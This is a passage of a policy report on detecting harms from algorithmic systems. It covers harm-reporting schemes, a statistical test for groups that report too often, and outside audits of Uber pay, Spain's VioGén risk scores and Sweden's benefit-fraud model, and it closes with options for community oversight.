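The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of possible side effects. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the FDA run it, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes. Patients may report, and manufacturers and health professionals must report some events. A single report can't show that a vaccine caused an illness, because some people would have fallen ill anyway. Analysts therefore look for illnesses reported unusually often after a particular vaccine.

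According to Dai and colleagues, VAERS gave the first sign of many medically important side effects. It also helped to clarify a problem that doctors had noticed in early 2021, when they described individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers did not establish that the risk was concentrated among young men until they analysed the VAERS reports together.

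The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, takes complaints about lenders, debt collectors and other financial companies and forwards each one to the company, which must respond. Dai and colleagues consider this a missed opportunity. They know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from combining the complaints, although academic researchers have found worrying patterns in them.

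Jacobs (2026), a data reporter at ProPublica, gives a more favourable account in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*. Jacobs writes that the complaints helped federal investigators and regulators spot problems, and used them repeatedly in ProPublica's reporting. The complaints therefore seem to have helped oversight when somebody chose to look through them, whereas VAERS analysts look for patterns routinely.

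The comparison doesn't prove that aggregation alone made the difference. Vaccine analysts know roughly how many people of each age received a vaccine, and they count conditions that doctors diagnose. Financial complaints cover many companies, products and kinds of grievance, so a normal number of complaints is harder to estimate.

The complaints have also become harder to interpret. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. The CFPB blamed the increase on abuse by social media influencers and credit repair firms, which charge people to dispute entries in their credit records. In August 2026 it stopped publishing complainants' own accounts, which they had been able to make public for over a decade, saying the accounts were unverified, one-sided and of minimal use.

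Those are good reasons not to treat a complaint as proven, or the number of complaints as a rate of harm. They are weaker reasons to stop publication, because outsiders can no longer search new accounts for patterns the regulator has missed.

### Designing the scheme

An agency that runs the reporting system itself can act on a pattern but may prefer to ignore it, while an outsider is more independent but has less information. In the invented agency's case, an independent body could collect the reports, and the agency could supply the number of applicants in each group. The same trade-off applies to choosing who sets the criteria.

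*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends that a new reporting system for AI start with narrowly defined, severe events, because broad criteria can bring in so many trivial reports that serious ones are overlooked. The system would require reports of those severe events and accept voluntary reports of lesser harms. Voluntary reports matter most at a benefits agency, where a two-month delay may look minor in each case but still harm hundreds of people a year.

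The form should ask what happened, when, and with what consequences, and leave space for anything else. It should not ask whether the scoring system caused the problem, since most applicants have no way of knowing. Questions about age, disability or ethnicity need to use the same categories as the agency's figures for all applicants, or nobody can compare the reports with those figures. The form can also record non-demographic categories, such as which office handled the case, and the reports may then show that one office causes most of the delays.

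**Protection from retaliation.** US aviation offers a useful model. Pilots and others can report safety incidents in confidence to NASA, which runs the scheme for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that can suspend their licences. Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 reporting systems and found that people who report to the aviation scheme are also protected from civil liability and FAA enforcement. The AI Incident Database offers no formal protection.

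Pilots need protection because they may be reporting their own mistakes, while a benefits claimant is more likely to fear another investigation or a hostile caseworker. Having an independent body collect reports, instead of the agency that makes the decisions, would help with both fears. The body could withhold names from the agency, and a written rule could forbid the agency to investigate someone for reporting. To check that the rule works, the body could compare how often the agency later investigates people who reported and similar people who did not.

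**Privacy.** Complete anonymity would prevent this check and make it hard to tell whether ten reports came from one person or ten. Giving each person a code that only the independent body can link to their name is a reasonable compromise. Removing names does not make the comments safe to publish, because a rare illness and a neighbourhood may be enough to identify someone. The body could publish totals and short paraphrases instead.

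**Languages and offline access.** An online form in the official language will miss many of the people with the most to report. According to Dai and colleagues, Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, asked volunteers to report YouTube recommendations they regretted and found that non-English speakers were the worst affected. An English-only scheme might have missed this. The invented agency's letters could invite reports in every language its applicants commonly use, and include a phone number, a reply-paid card and the address of a community organisation that helps people fill in the card.

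Adding a new way to report changes the mix of people who report. If the independent body opened a phone line in group A's main language in June, group A's share of the reports would probably rise in July even if nothing had changed at the agency. The body should therefore record how each report arrived and allow for changes in who reports when it looks for trends.

**Inviting reports.** The best time to invite reports is right after the harm happens. If the agency included the invitation whenever it wrote to tell an applicant that an investigation had found nothing, everyone it had needlessly delayed would hear about the scheme. Paying for reports would bring in more, but might also attract false ones. A safer way to encourage reporting is to tell people what changed because of their reports.

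### A test for groups that report too often

If a scheme receives 300 reports and 100 come from one group, whether that is a lot depends on the group's size and how readily its members report. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that accounts for both.

The test raises an alarm if there is strong evidence that a group's share of the reports is more than β (beta) times its share of the population that the system affects. For example, if a group makes up 20% of applicants and β is 1.2, the group would have to supply more than 24% of reports in the long run.

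Over-representation among the reports doesn't by itself show that a group suffers more harm, because its members may simply report more. To deal with this, Dai, Gradu and colleagues define a report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. It includes false reports. Call this ratio ρ (rho) for the whole population and ρ_G for group G. The proof then has four steps:

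1. A group's share of reports divided by its share of the population equals its reports per member divided by reports per member of the whole population. This is Bayes' rule.
2. Reports per member equal the rate of harm multiplied by the report-to-incidence ratio.
3. Therefore, share of reports / share of population = relative risk × (ρ_G / ρ).
4. If ρ_G is at most b times ρ, and the left-hand side is at least β, the group's relative risk must be at least β/b.

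If a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, and its ratio of reports to harm is at most 1.25 times the average, its relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4. The 1.25 limit is the weak point, because analysts can't determine it from the reports and must estimate it from other evidence or assume it.

With different assumptions, the same comparison gives a minimum for the group's actual rate of harm. Let t be the rate at which harmed members of the group report, and f the rate at which unharmed members report, each divided by the average reporting rate in the whole population. If t is greater than f:

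Rate of harm ≥ (β − f) / (t − f)

With β at 1.5, t at 2 and f at 1, at least half the group has suffered the harm.

One version is a betting test, like the one for the agency's records, but with a separate pot for each group. The gambler bets that the next report will come from the group:

New pot = old pot × [1 + λ(x − β × the group's share of the population)]

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ again sets the size of the bet. The alarm sounds when a pot reaches the number of groups divided by the permitted false-alarm risk. With 10 groups and a 10% risk, a pot must reach 100.

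Dai, Gradu and colleagues also tried a simpler test, which counts each group's reports and raises an alarm when the count exceeds the expected number by a set margin. They used a wide margin, which guarantees the limit on false alarms, and a narrower one, which keeps to that limit only approximately when there are few reports.

### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

To find out how quickly the test would have identified young men's risk of myocarditis, Dai, Gradu and colleagues ran it on VAERS reports in the order in which they arrived in 2021. They divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex, and allowed a 10% risk of any false alarm. They started with a β of 2, on the assumption that no group makes false reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. The betting test gave these results:

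| β | Alarm for men aged 18–29 | Alarm for males aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| 2.5 | 69 reports (28 March) | 259 reports (11 May) |
| 3 | 80 reports (5 April) | 302 reports (15 May) |

The younger group's alarm came later partly because US regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. The order in which reports arrived also affected how soon an alarm came. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the betting test with β set to 2 raised an alarm within 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles.

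The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew what to look for. They selected reports that mentioned myocarditis, which an analyst in early 2021 would have done only after reading the doctors' case studies. They also had to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated by multiplying the share in each age band by the share of each sex, but men and women of the same age may not have been equally likely to get the vaccine. Finally, health professionals must report some events to VAERS, whereas reports about a benefits scheme would depend entirely on affected people coming forward.

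### Mortgage refusals

In 2021 The Markup, a US news organisation, analysed 2019 data that lenders must disclose about mortgage applications. It found substantial racial disparities in approvals even after accounting for applicants' finances, including the ratio of their debts to their income. Dai, Gradu and colleagues asked whether reports from refused applicants could have revealed the same problem. They used applications for conventional loans at three of the largest lenders, and formed 115 groups from combinations of race, sex and age. They defined harm as the refusal of a loan to someone with a healthy debt-to-income ratio.

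No reports existed, so the study simulated them in three ways. In the "correlated" model, refused applicants with the healthiest finances were the most likely to report (90%) and those with the weakest were the least likely (10%). In the "all denials" model, everyone who was refused a loan reported it. The "anti-correlated" model reversed the reporting rates of the "correlated" model, so most reports came from people whose refusal was not the harm in question. The table shows the average number of reports before the betting test raised its first alarm.

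| β | Correlated | All denials | Anti-correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the number of reports needed to trigger an alarm by a factor of 11 to 26. In one of the 100 runs with correlated reporting at a β of 1.8, the test had not raised an alarm after 40,000 reports. Dai, Gradu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, since changing β in this way does not invalidate the test.

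The betting test found groups that were worse off. The first group it identified had an average relative risk between 1.65 and 1.98, depending on the setting. When reporting was less reliable, the test raised alarms faster, but the groups it identified were less severely harmed.

The simple test with the narrow margin was even faster, but riskier. With anti-correlated reports and a β of 1.6, it raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, for groups whose average relative risk was only 1.05. This is consistent with the proof, which guaranteed almost nothing in that model because one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average, making β/b about 0.6.

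The simulation can't show how long such an alarm would take in practice. If everyone were a tenth as likely to report, the test would need the same number of reports, but they would take ten times as long to collect. A healthy debt-to-income ratio also doesn't prove that a refusal was wrong, because lenders consider other things, so an alarm would be a reason to examine the files.

### How many reports the benefits agency would need

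Suppose 10% of the people the hypothetical agency needlessly investigates report it, regardless of their group. Each year, group A sends 90 reports and everyone else sends 182. Group A makes up 20% of applicants but sends 33% of reports. That is about 1.65 times its share of applicants, which equals its relative risk.

The independent body tests 10 groups with a β of 1.2 and a 10% false-alarm risk, so a pot must reach 100. If λ is 0.5, each report from group A raises the group's pot by 38%, and each report from anyone else lowers it by 12%. The pot then reaches 100 after about 220 reports, or ten months. This is close to the fastest possible, because 0.5 is almost the ideal bet for this disparity. In practice the body would have to learn the ideal bet as reports came in, so reaching 100 would take longer.

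Testing the agency's records takes just over four weeks to detect a similar disparity, plus the wait for investigations to close. Reports are therefore a poor substitute for records when the agency can count the harm, but they are valuable for harms it can't count and for outsiders who can't see its records.

The wait is much longer if the body wants firmer evidence. Suppose it wants to be confident that group A's relative risk is at least 1.2, but allows that the group's report-to-incidence ratio might be 1.25 times the average. It then needs a β of 1.5, and the alarm would take about 2,070 reports, or more than seven years. The wait is also long for small groups. For a group with 2% of applicants and the same relative risk as group A, the alarm would take about 2,900 reports even at a β of 1.2, or over ten years.

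The first alarm comes sooner when more people report. If invitations in the agency's letters raised the share who report from 10% to 30%, the first alarm for group A would take just over three months instead of ten.

The limit on false alarms assumes that reports are independent. With these bets, 15 consecutive reports from group A would be enough to raise its pot from 1 to 100, so a community organisation that helped its members report on the same afternoon could set off the alarm. It may well have found a real problem that people had been too afraid or too busy to report. But the statistical guarantee no longer applies, and the reviewers need to know that the reports came in together.

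### When the people harmed most report least

Now suppose that only 5% of group A's cleared applicants report, half the rate of everyone else. The group sends 45 reports a year and the others still send 182. Group A's share of reports falls to 20%, the same as its share of applicants, so comparing the two shares no longer reveals the harm, even though the harm is unchanged.

Less severe under-reporting also delays the alarm. If group A's members reported at 80% of the others' rate, the test would need about 920 reports to raise an alarm, which would take more than three and a half years. Below about 64%, group A's long-run share of reports would be under 24%, and the test could raise an alarm only by chance.

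Measuring differences in reporting is difficult, because a low number of reports can mean either few problems or few people reporting them.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to separate how often problems occur in public places from how readily people report them. They analysed 223,416 requests that New Yorkers made about street trees between 2017 and 2020. The first report of a fallen branch shows that the problem exists, and the number of further reports before the city responds indicates how readily people in that neighbourhood report problems.

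In an invented example, two neighbourhoods each have ten fallen branches, and the city leaves each branch for 20 days after the first report. During that time, the first neighbourhood sends 40 further reports, or one every five days per branch, and the second sends 10, or one every 20 days per branch. If people report at a steady rate, the first report came an average of five days after a branch fell in the first neighbourhood and 20 days after in the second.

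In the real data, Liu and colleagues estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition would wait 2.2 days for its first report in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. For a typical problem with roots or pavements, the waits were 111 and 221 days. Neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents reported similar problems faster, even after the researchers allowed for population density. Reporting speeds also differed widely between neighbourhoods in a set of more than 900,000 Chicago reports, although some of the links with income and other characteristics were different there.

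These differences affect who gets help quickly. Including the estimated wait for a report, the city resolved the most dangerous tree problems within about two days of their occurrence in Manhattan and about 14 days in Queens. Liu and colleagues suggest that the city inspect neighbourhoods with low reporting rates without waiting for reports, and prioritise problems that have probably gone unreported longest. The parks department was considering both suggestions.

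The method needs several people to notice the same problem and report it independently, so it doesn't easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in a flat or a late benefit payment. But the invented agency knows how many people it investigated and cleared. It can use that count to estimate each group's rate of reporting harm, and then apply the rate to a harm it can't count, such as missed rent.

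| Invented figures, one year | Group A | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants investigated, then cleared | 900 | 1,820 |
| Reports of a needless investigation | 45 | 182 |
| Reporting rate | 5% | 10% |
| Reports of missed rent | 9 | 36 |
| Estimated number who missed rent | 180 | 360 |

Before the correction, the two groups seem to miss rent equally often, at about 1.1 reports per 1,000 applicants. After it, the estimated rate in group A is twice that in the other group. The correction assumes that people who would report a delay are just as likely to report missed rent. With only nine reports, chance alone also makes the estimate for group A uncertain, with a range of about 80 to 340 people who missed rent.

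Analysts can use the same estimate to adjust the test. Group A's report-to-incidence ratio is about 0.6 times the average, and the proof also works when b is below 1. To detect a relative risk of 1.2, β should therefore be 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. The alarm then sounds when there is strong evidence that group A supplies more than 14.4% of reports. This restores the signal, but detection would take about 420 reports, or almost two years, because the correction can't replace the information in reports that nobody made.

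Asking affected people directly is often better than waiting for them to report problems. The independent body could phone a random sample of cleared applicants each month, with extra calls to groups that seldom report. An outside administrator without access to the agency's records could use the same calls to estimate reporting rates. If a group sends almost no reports, the body should call people in that group before concluding that they have no problems.

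### Reading what people write

The test can detect only harms that someone has already named, and unexpected harms are more likely to turn up in people's own words. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied doctors' comments on an AI medical scribe, which listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. Doctors at a large US hospital system could comment on each draft, and the researchers collected these comments from June 2024 to October 2025.

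The doctors commented on 467 of 50,123 consultations, less than 1%. Software grouped the comments by topic, and the researchers checked the groups by hand. In the first run, the software set aside 148 comments as not fitting any topic, although they clearly included safety problems. The researchers then removed 77 comments that had nothing to do with safety and ran the software again on the rest, which separated the types of error more clearly.

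Medication errors, such as wrong names and doses, were the largest topic, with 72 comments (18.5% of the remainder). Other comments described notes that attributed a statement to the wrong person, left out a discussion of the risks of surgery, or listed a condition the patient did not have. A wrong dose in a patient's notes can affect later treatment, so these comments are useful warnings even though the study did not establish whether any patient was harmed.

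The numbers are much less useful for judging how common each error is. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never commented, and one doctor wrote 151 of the 467 comments. The second-largest topic, problems specific to sleep medicine, seems to have come mainly from one sleep specialist, so its size isn't good evidence that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine. The researchers tried a simple adjustment for unusually active doctors, but it did not work. A scheme that tests for over-represented groups could at least count each person once for each type of problem, so that one persistent reporter can't set off an alarm alone.

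The absence of a comment did not show that a draft note was accurate either, because a doctor may correct a mistake without reporting it. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, Raj Ratwani, a researcher at the US hospital group MedStar Health, said the group's evaluations had found multiple errors in each consultation's draft notes. The two sources may cover different products and define errors differently, but the gap is so wide that comments probably capture only a small fraction of the mistakes.

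Dai, Huang and colleagues also surveyed doctors who used scribe software from several suppliers, and analysed 428 responses from 279 of them. Some said it reduced mistakes because they no longer had to type while listening. Anyone who read only the error reports would miss that benefit, and might withdraw a tool that was safer than the doctors' own typing.

All the comments came from doctors, who are the scribe's users. The scheme did not include the patients whose records contained the errors, although they would be the first to know that a note listed a drug they had never taken. A hospital that lets patients read their notes online could put a button for reporting mistakes next to the text. It could also let patients check their notes by phone or at the next appointment.

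## Using evidence gathered outside the organisation

Comparing groups through a reporting scheme requires knowing how many people in each group the system affects. Organisations often don't share those figures, so unions, journalists and rights groups have had to look for other evidence.

### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Public records requests | How a public body's system works, or what its own tests found | The body may refuse, and private firms are usually exempt |
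| Pooled personal data | What happened to the people who contribute | Contributors may differ from everyone else |
| Test cases in matched pairs | Whether changing one characteristic changes the decision | It takes many cases, and false applications may be illegal |
| Surveys and interviews | Harms and mistakes that never enter the records | They give no reliable rate without a random sample |
| Leaked or court-ordered documents | What the organisation knew and how it built the system | They depend on a source or a lawsuit, and can take years |

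Records requests are most useful when the organisation has already done the analysis. In Britain, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used one to obtain the Department for Work and Pensions' assessment of a model that selects benefit claims for fraud checks. The February 2024 assessment found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. Statistical significance doesn't show how large the disparities were.

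Matched test cases come closest to proving cause. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented CVs with randomly assigned names to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with white-sounding names got about 50% more replies than those with Black-sounding names.

This method would be hard to use on the invented benefits agency, which investigates 15% of group A and 8.75% of everyone else. Even if membership of group A explained the whole gap, testers would need about 420 pairs of false benefit claims to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test could also miss the harm if the model penalises the neighbourhoods where group A lives, because two applications with the same address would get the same score.

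Lawsuits can reveal how a system works. In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities sued after the state cut their care budgets, and the case forced the state to disclose the budget formula, which it had called a trade secret. In 2016 a judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable to be constitutional.

### FairFare and ride-share drivers' pay

Uber uses algorithms to set both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay. In 2023 a Colorado union was preparing a second attempt at a state law to make ride-share companies more open. Some organisers thought the first bill had failed because legislators trusted lobbyists who could quote the companies' internal data. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built a tool with the union to give drivers data of their own (*FairFare*, 2025).

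The union chose to measure the take rate, the share of the fare that the company keeps:

Take rate = platform fees / (passenger's price − tips) × 100

The researchers first proposed putting a QR code in each car so that passengers could enter what they had paid. Drivers objected that a passenger's complaint could get them removed from the app. Drivers now link their Uber accounts through Argyle, a company that retrieves gig workers' pay records, and FairFare collects their trip histories. To check the data, one researcher drove another on several Uber rides, and Argyle's figures matched what both saw in the app.

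Forty-five drivers contributed data on 76,625 rides from January 2017 to November 2024. On average, the passenger paid $24.71, the driver received $13.60 plus a $2.82 tip, and Uber charged $7.44 in fees. Uber's average take rate was 30%. It peaked at about 44% in 2021–22 and fell to about 24% in 2024.

According to Calacci and colleagues, ride-share companies often dismiss drivers' evidence as cherry-picked and unrepresentative. FairFare largely avoids cherry-picking because it retrieves a driver's whole history instead of a few chosen screenshots. But the sample may still be unrepresentative, because the union recruited the drivers by email, on WhatsApp and at the airport, and those who joined may work different hours or areas from other drivers. Adding more rides from the same 45 drivers can't correct that. More than 500 drivers across the US had contributed by late November 2024, but they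 were also volunteers.

Some of the analysis also favours the union's case. The researchers removed rides on which Uber's fee was negative, usually because the passenger had a discount, and this raises the average take rate. They also conclude that Uber keeps a larger share when demand pushes up prices, and on airport trips. That conclusion depends on comparing the most common take rates, which were 39% for high-demand rides and 27% for others. The averages were much closer, at 31% for high-demand rides and 30% for all rides, and the airport average was slightly lower, at 29%. The take rate also doesn't measure profit, because a company pays costs such as insurance out of its fees.

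Colorado's governor signed the law in June 2024. Since February 2025, companies have had to show drivers what the passenger paid and what the driver received, on a single screen. The law does not cap the share of the fare that companies can keep, and legislators did not prioritise minimum pay. Two union organisers said in an interview that the data had helped them negotiate, but the researchers could not trace any of the law's wording to the data. The researchers add that the organisers may have been reluctant to criticise a team they wanted to keep working with, and that one researcher works part-time for the union.

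To determine how much Uber keeps, an auditor would need the fare, the driver's pay and a fee breakdown for a random sample of all Colorado trips, with codes in place of drivers' names. The new law gives each driver figures only for their own trips, so a union would still have to pool them.

### VioGén and the risk of domestic violence

Since 2007, police in most of Spain have used a system called VioGén when a woman reports a violent partner or former partner. In the version that outsiders audited, an officer recorded whether each of 35 risk factors was present. A formula added up the weighted answers and assigned one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme", which determined how much police protection she got. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, and they left it unchanged in about 95% of cases. The formula is simpler than most machine learning models, but outsiders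 have the same problem checking it.

Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, approached the Interior Ministry in 2018 and later offered a free, confidential audit, which the ministry never accepted. In 2021 Eticas began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which runs a network of women who have survived domestic violence. Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022) combines court records of killings with interviews.

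The records covered 475 women killed by partners or former partners between 2009 and 2019 in the regions that use VioGén. Of these, 347 (73%) had never reported the man to the police, so VioGén had never scored them. Eticas checked how many of the other 126 had received a protection order:

| Women killed after reporting | Had an order | Had no order | Share with an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| With children | 48 | 52 | 48% |
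| Without children | 6 | 15 | 29% |
| All, including 5 not recorded either way | 55 | 71 | 44% |

The data can't support Eticas's firm conclusion that VioGén systematically gave lower scores to women without children. Only 21 of the women had no children, and chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. The court records also contained no VioGén scores. Eticas treated the lack of a protection order as a sign of a low score, but judges decide on those orders, and Eticas acknowledges that its figures reflect the whole system, including the judges.

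The records also leave out every woman who survived. If VioGén rated a woman as high risk and police protection saved her life, she would not be in the records. The 44% therefore doesn't show what share of women in serious danger the system identifies.

Eticas held phone interviews with 31 women who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021, and surveyed seven lawyers. More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it in shock, straight after an assault, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. About a third did not know their risk level. One migrant said that police in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country, while police in another city treated her well and VioGén rated her as high risk.

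VioGén's developers had reported an AUC of 0.80 for its homicide risk scale. Such a validation study takes the recorded answers as given, so it can't detect when an officer misunderstood a frightened woman or turned her away. The women in Eticas's study came from one foundation's network, and Eticas says its findings don't generalise, but they do show that these failures happen.

The government had refused an outside audit of VioGén and had not published comprehensive data on how well it worked, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which reprints a New York Times investigation. The Interior Ministry defended the system and said the government was the first to criticise itself over mistakes. *Policía predictiva*, by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues, cites research by VioGén's developers which found that using the system reduces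 repeat violence, but adds that the shortage of data prevents outside researchers from detecting problems.

The system has since changed. Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory reports in *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025) that VioGén 2 began operating in October 2024 and that a new police protocol took effect on 1 July 2025. According to the trade union confederation CCOO, the protocol abolishes the "unappreciated" level and leaves four, the lowest of which is "low". In 2021 the abolished level covered 45% of active cases. Police must also enter more information about each victim.

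Officials described these changes as a long-planned update, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), so it isn't clear how much outside criticism contributed. Removing the label is an improvement for women who felt police had not believed them. It will make them safer only if police do more for women at the "low" level than they did for women at the level that was removed.

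To resolve the dispute, an auditor would need a record of every case, with names removed, showing the questionnaire answers, the risk score, any change the officer made to it, the judge's decision, the protection given and any later violence. The auditor could then separate VioGén's errors from the courts'. Comparing women who scored just above a threshold with those just below it would also help to show whether the extra protection works, since the two groups should otherwise be similar.

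### Sweden's scoring of parents

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency pays parents who take time off work to care for a sick child. It used a machine learning model to choose which claims to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports (2024), working with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, first asked for information about such models in October 2021. Over three years the agency rejected nearly all their requests, including one for figures it had already published in its annual reports.

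The journalists got the data from another public body. In 2018 the agency's supervisor, ISF, had reported that the model did not treat applicants equally. ISF released the data behind its report even though the agency had refused to. The data covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017, of whom the model had chosen 5,082 and the agency had picked 1,047 at random. Because of the random cases, the journalists could estimate how often each group made mistakes and how many applicants belonged to it. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* gives these ratios between groups:

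| Comparison | Selected by the model | Wrongly selected, among people with no mistake | Share of selections that found a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree to degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below to above median income | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

In the last column, a ratio above 1 means the model was right more often about the first group. On that measure, the model was right more often about three of the four groups it investigated most. Women fared worse than men on every measure. In the random cases, women made no more mistakes than men, so a difference in base rates can't explain the gap.

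The absolute risk of being selected was small, about one in 190 if the model scored all of the roughly 978,000 people who applied that year, as Lighthouse Reports assumed. The data were seven years old when the story appeared, and the journalists could not combine characteristics to check results for women with a foreign background, for example. Without access to the model, they could not tell what caused the disparities.

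The agency had rejected ISF's conclusions, but it did not dispute the journalists' findings or method. It argued that an investigation is no disadvantage because a human makes the final decision, and that its models were more accurate than random selection. The journalists replied that payments are delayed during an investigation, and that some parents had been left without money for essentials. The agency's first argument is also hard to reconcile with its own equal treatment test, which would be unnecessary if selection did no harm.

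That test was very lenient. A group failed the first step only if its share of the model's selections was at least double or at most half its share of the random cases, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random cases, so the model could have selected about 3.5 women for every man and still passed. Most groups in the 2017 data passed this step. People with degrees failed it because their share had halved, but they passed the second step, so the agency would not have had to change the model.

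The agency said it had to keep details secret because fraud was widespread. But when it estimated fraud, it treated mistakes as deliberate in any application with two or more wrongly paid days, without checking intent. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of applications with mistakes were classed as fraudulent. With a cut-off of four days, the share would have been just over 6%.

The investigation led to an official inquiry. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, began examining the agency in June 2025 and cited the journalists' article in its *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). In September the agency replied that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped in order to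 assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. It had no plans to bring the model back, because it now receives absence data from employers.

The timing suggests that outside pressure mattered, but the closure left the main dispute unsettled. An auditor could resolve it with the model, its inputs, recent random checks, and records of how long each investigation delayed payment. IMY could have demanded much of this, but it closed the case once the model was no longer in use.

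### What users notice and what experts notice

People also find faults in systems they use every day. In 2021 Hong Shen and other researchers called this "everyday algorithm auditing". Dai and colleagues use the term to describe users sharing problems online and testing one another's suspicions. In 2020, for example, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatically cropped photo previews seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and they tested this with many more pictures. Twitter's own tests then found a small difference in the same direction, and the company stopped cropping most photos automatically.

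Researchers have since built tools to make such audits more systematic. IndieLabel, from 2022, predicts how a person would rate online comments and shows where a moderation model's ratings differ. In a trial, 17 people without technical training found faults that experts already knew about and others that experts had seldom reported, such as the removal of slurs that minority groups had reclaimed. The more recent WeAudit helps people compare and discuss the output of image generators.

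These tools suit systems that anyone can query repeatedly, but a benefits applicant gets one decision and can't change a detail to see whether the outcome changes. FairFare is a better model for high-stakes decisions because it pools decisions that organisations have already made.

The three investigations suggest that affected people and experts know different things. Drivers saw that they could lose their work because of the QR codes, a risk the researchers had not considered. But they also guessed that Uber's take rate was 55% on average, when their actual rate in that comparison was 33%. The Spanish women knew how police had asked the questions, which the scores don't record. No Swedish parent could have known that women were more likely to be wrongly selected, because the pattern appears only across thousands of cases. None of these studies compared affected people and experts on the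 same task, so they don't show which group finds more faults.

Organisers and auditors may want different things from the evidence. When FairFare's figures did not support what drivers believed, the organisers looked for other data that would. Single rides on which Uber kept 80% or more of the fare were especially useful to them, but an auditor would also want to know how common such rides are.

### Legal risks and safe access

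Gathering evidence can expose auditors and contributors to retaliation. Trip records show where and when a driver worked, and a company could ask a court to order the researchers to hand them over. Calacci and colleagues store names separately from trips and let drivers delete their data, but they acknowledge that this doesn't remove the risk. Drivers must also trust Argyle to collect their data, though the researchers plan to replace it with their own method.

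Tests that use false accounts carry risks for the testers. In 2020 a US federal court ruled that researchers who planned to test job sites with fictitious profiles would not commit a crime under the main federal hacking law just by breaking the sites' terms of service. A company can still close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

Organisations can reasonably withhold some information. A list of the inputs to a fraud model could help people evade detection, and records of domestic violence could put women in danger. These are reasons to restrict publication, but much weaker reasons to refuse a confidential audit, because an auditor can work on coded records in a secure room and take out only totals that someone has checked for privacy. The Swedish agency's case for withholding its fairness results was weaker still, because applicants can't change their sex or country of birth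 to avoid an investigation.

Spain's ministry didn't accept even a free, confidential audit, so outsiders need a legal right of access. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to certain data from the largest online platforms, but it doesn't cover police forces or benefits agencies.

Such a right would need to cover both the model and the outcomes. In earlier investigations in France and the Netherlands, Lighthouse Reports had working code but no record of whether the people flagged had done anything wrong. In Sweden it had the outcomes but no code. An auditor needs the outcomes to measure how often the model is wrong about each group, and the code to find out which details raise a person's score and tell the agency what to fix.

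## Giving affected communities a formal role in oversight

Even after a complete audit, the agency still has to decide what to do about the results. The people the system harms have a claim to share in that decision. After launch, they can take part in several ways, from joining a panel that advises the agency to joining a body that can veto the system's use.

### What each form needs

| Form | Information | Pay and staff | Authority |
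|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel, a standing group that comments on results and plans | Monitoring results for each group, complaints and planned changes | A fee for each meeting and a researcher who answers to the panel | A written reply to every recommendation by a set date |
| Seats on a review board, alongside experts and officials | The same papers as other members, with an adviser to explain them | The same fee as other members | Enough votes to block a decision |
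| Citizens' jury, a few dozen people chosen by lottery who hear witnesses for several days | Evidence from the agency and from its critics | Daily pay, childcare, interpreters and neutral organisers | A promise in advance to accept the verdict or explain why not |
| Required public hearing | The contract, test results and proposed rules, weeks ahead | Interpreters, and sessions outside working hours | No decision until the agency has answered the main objections |
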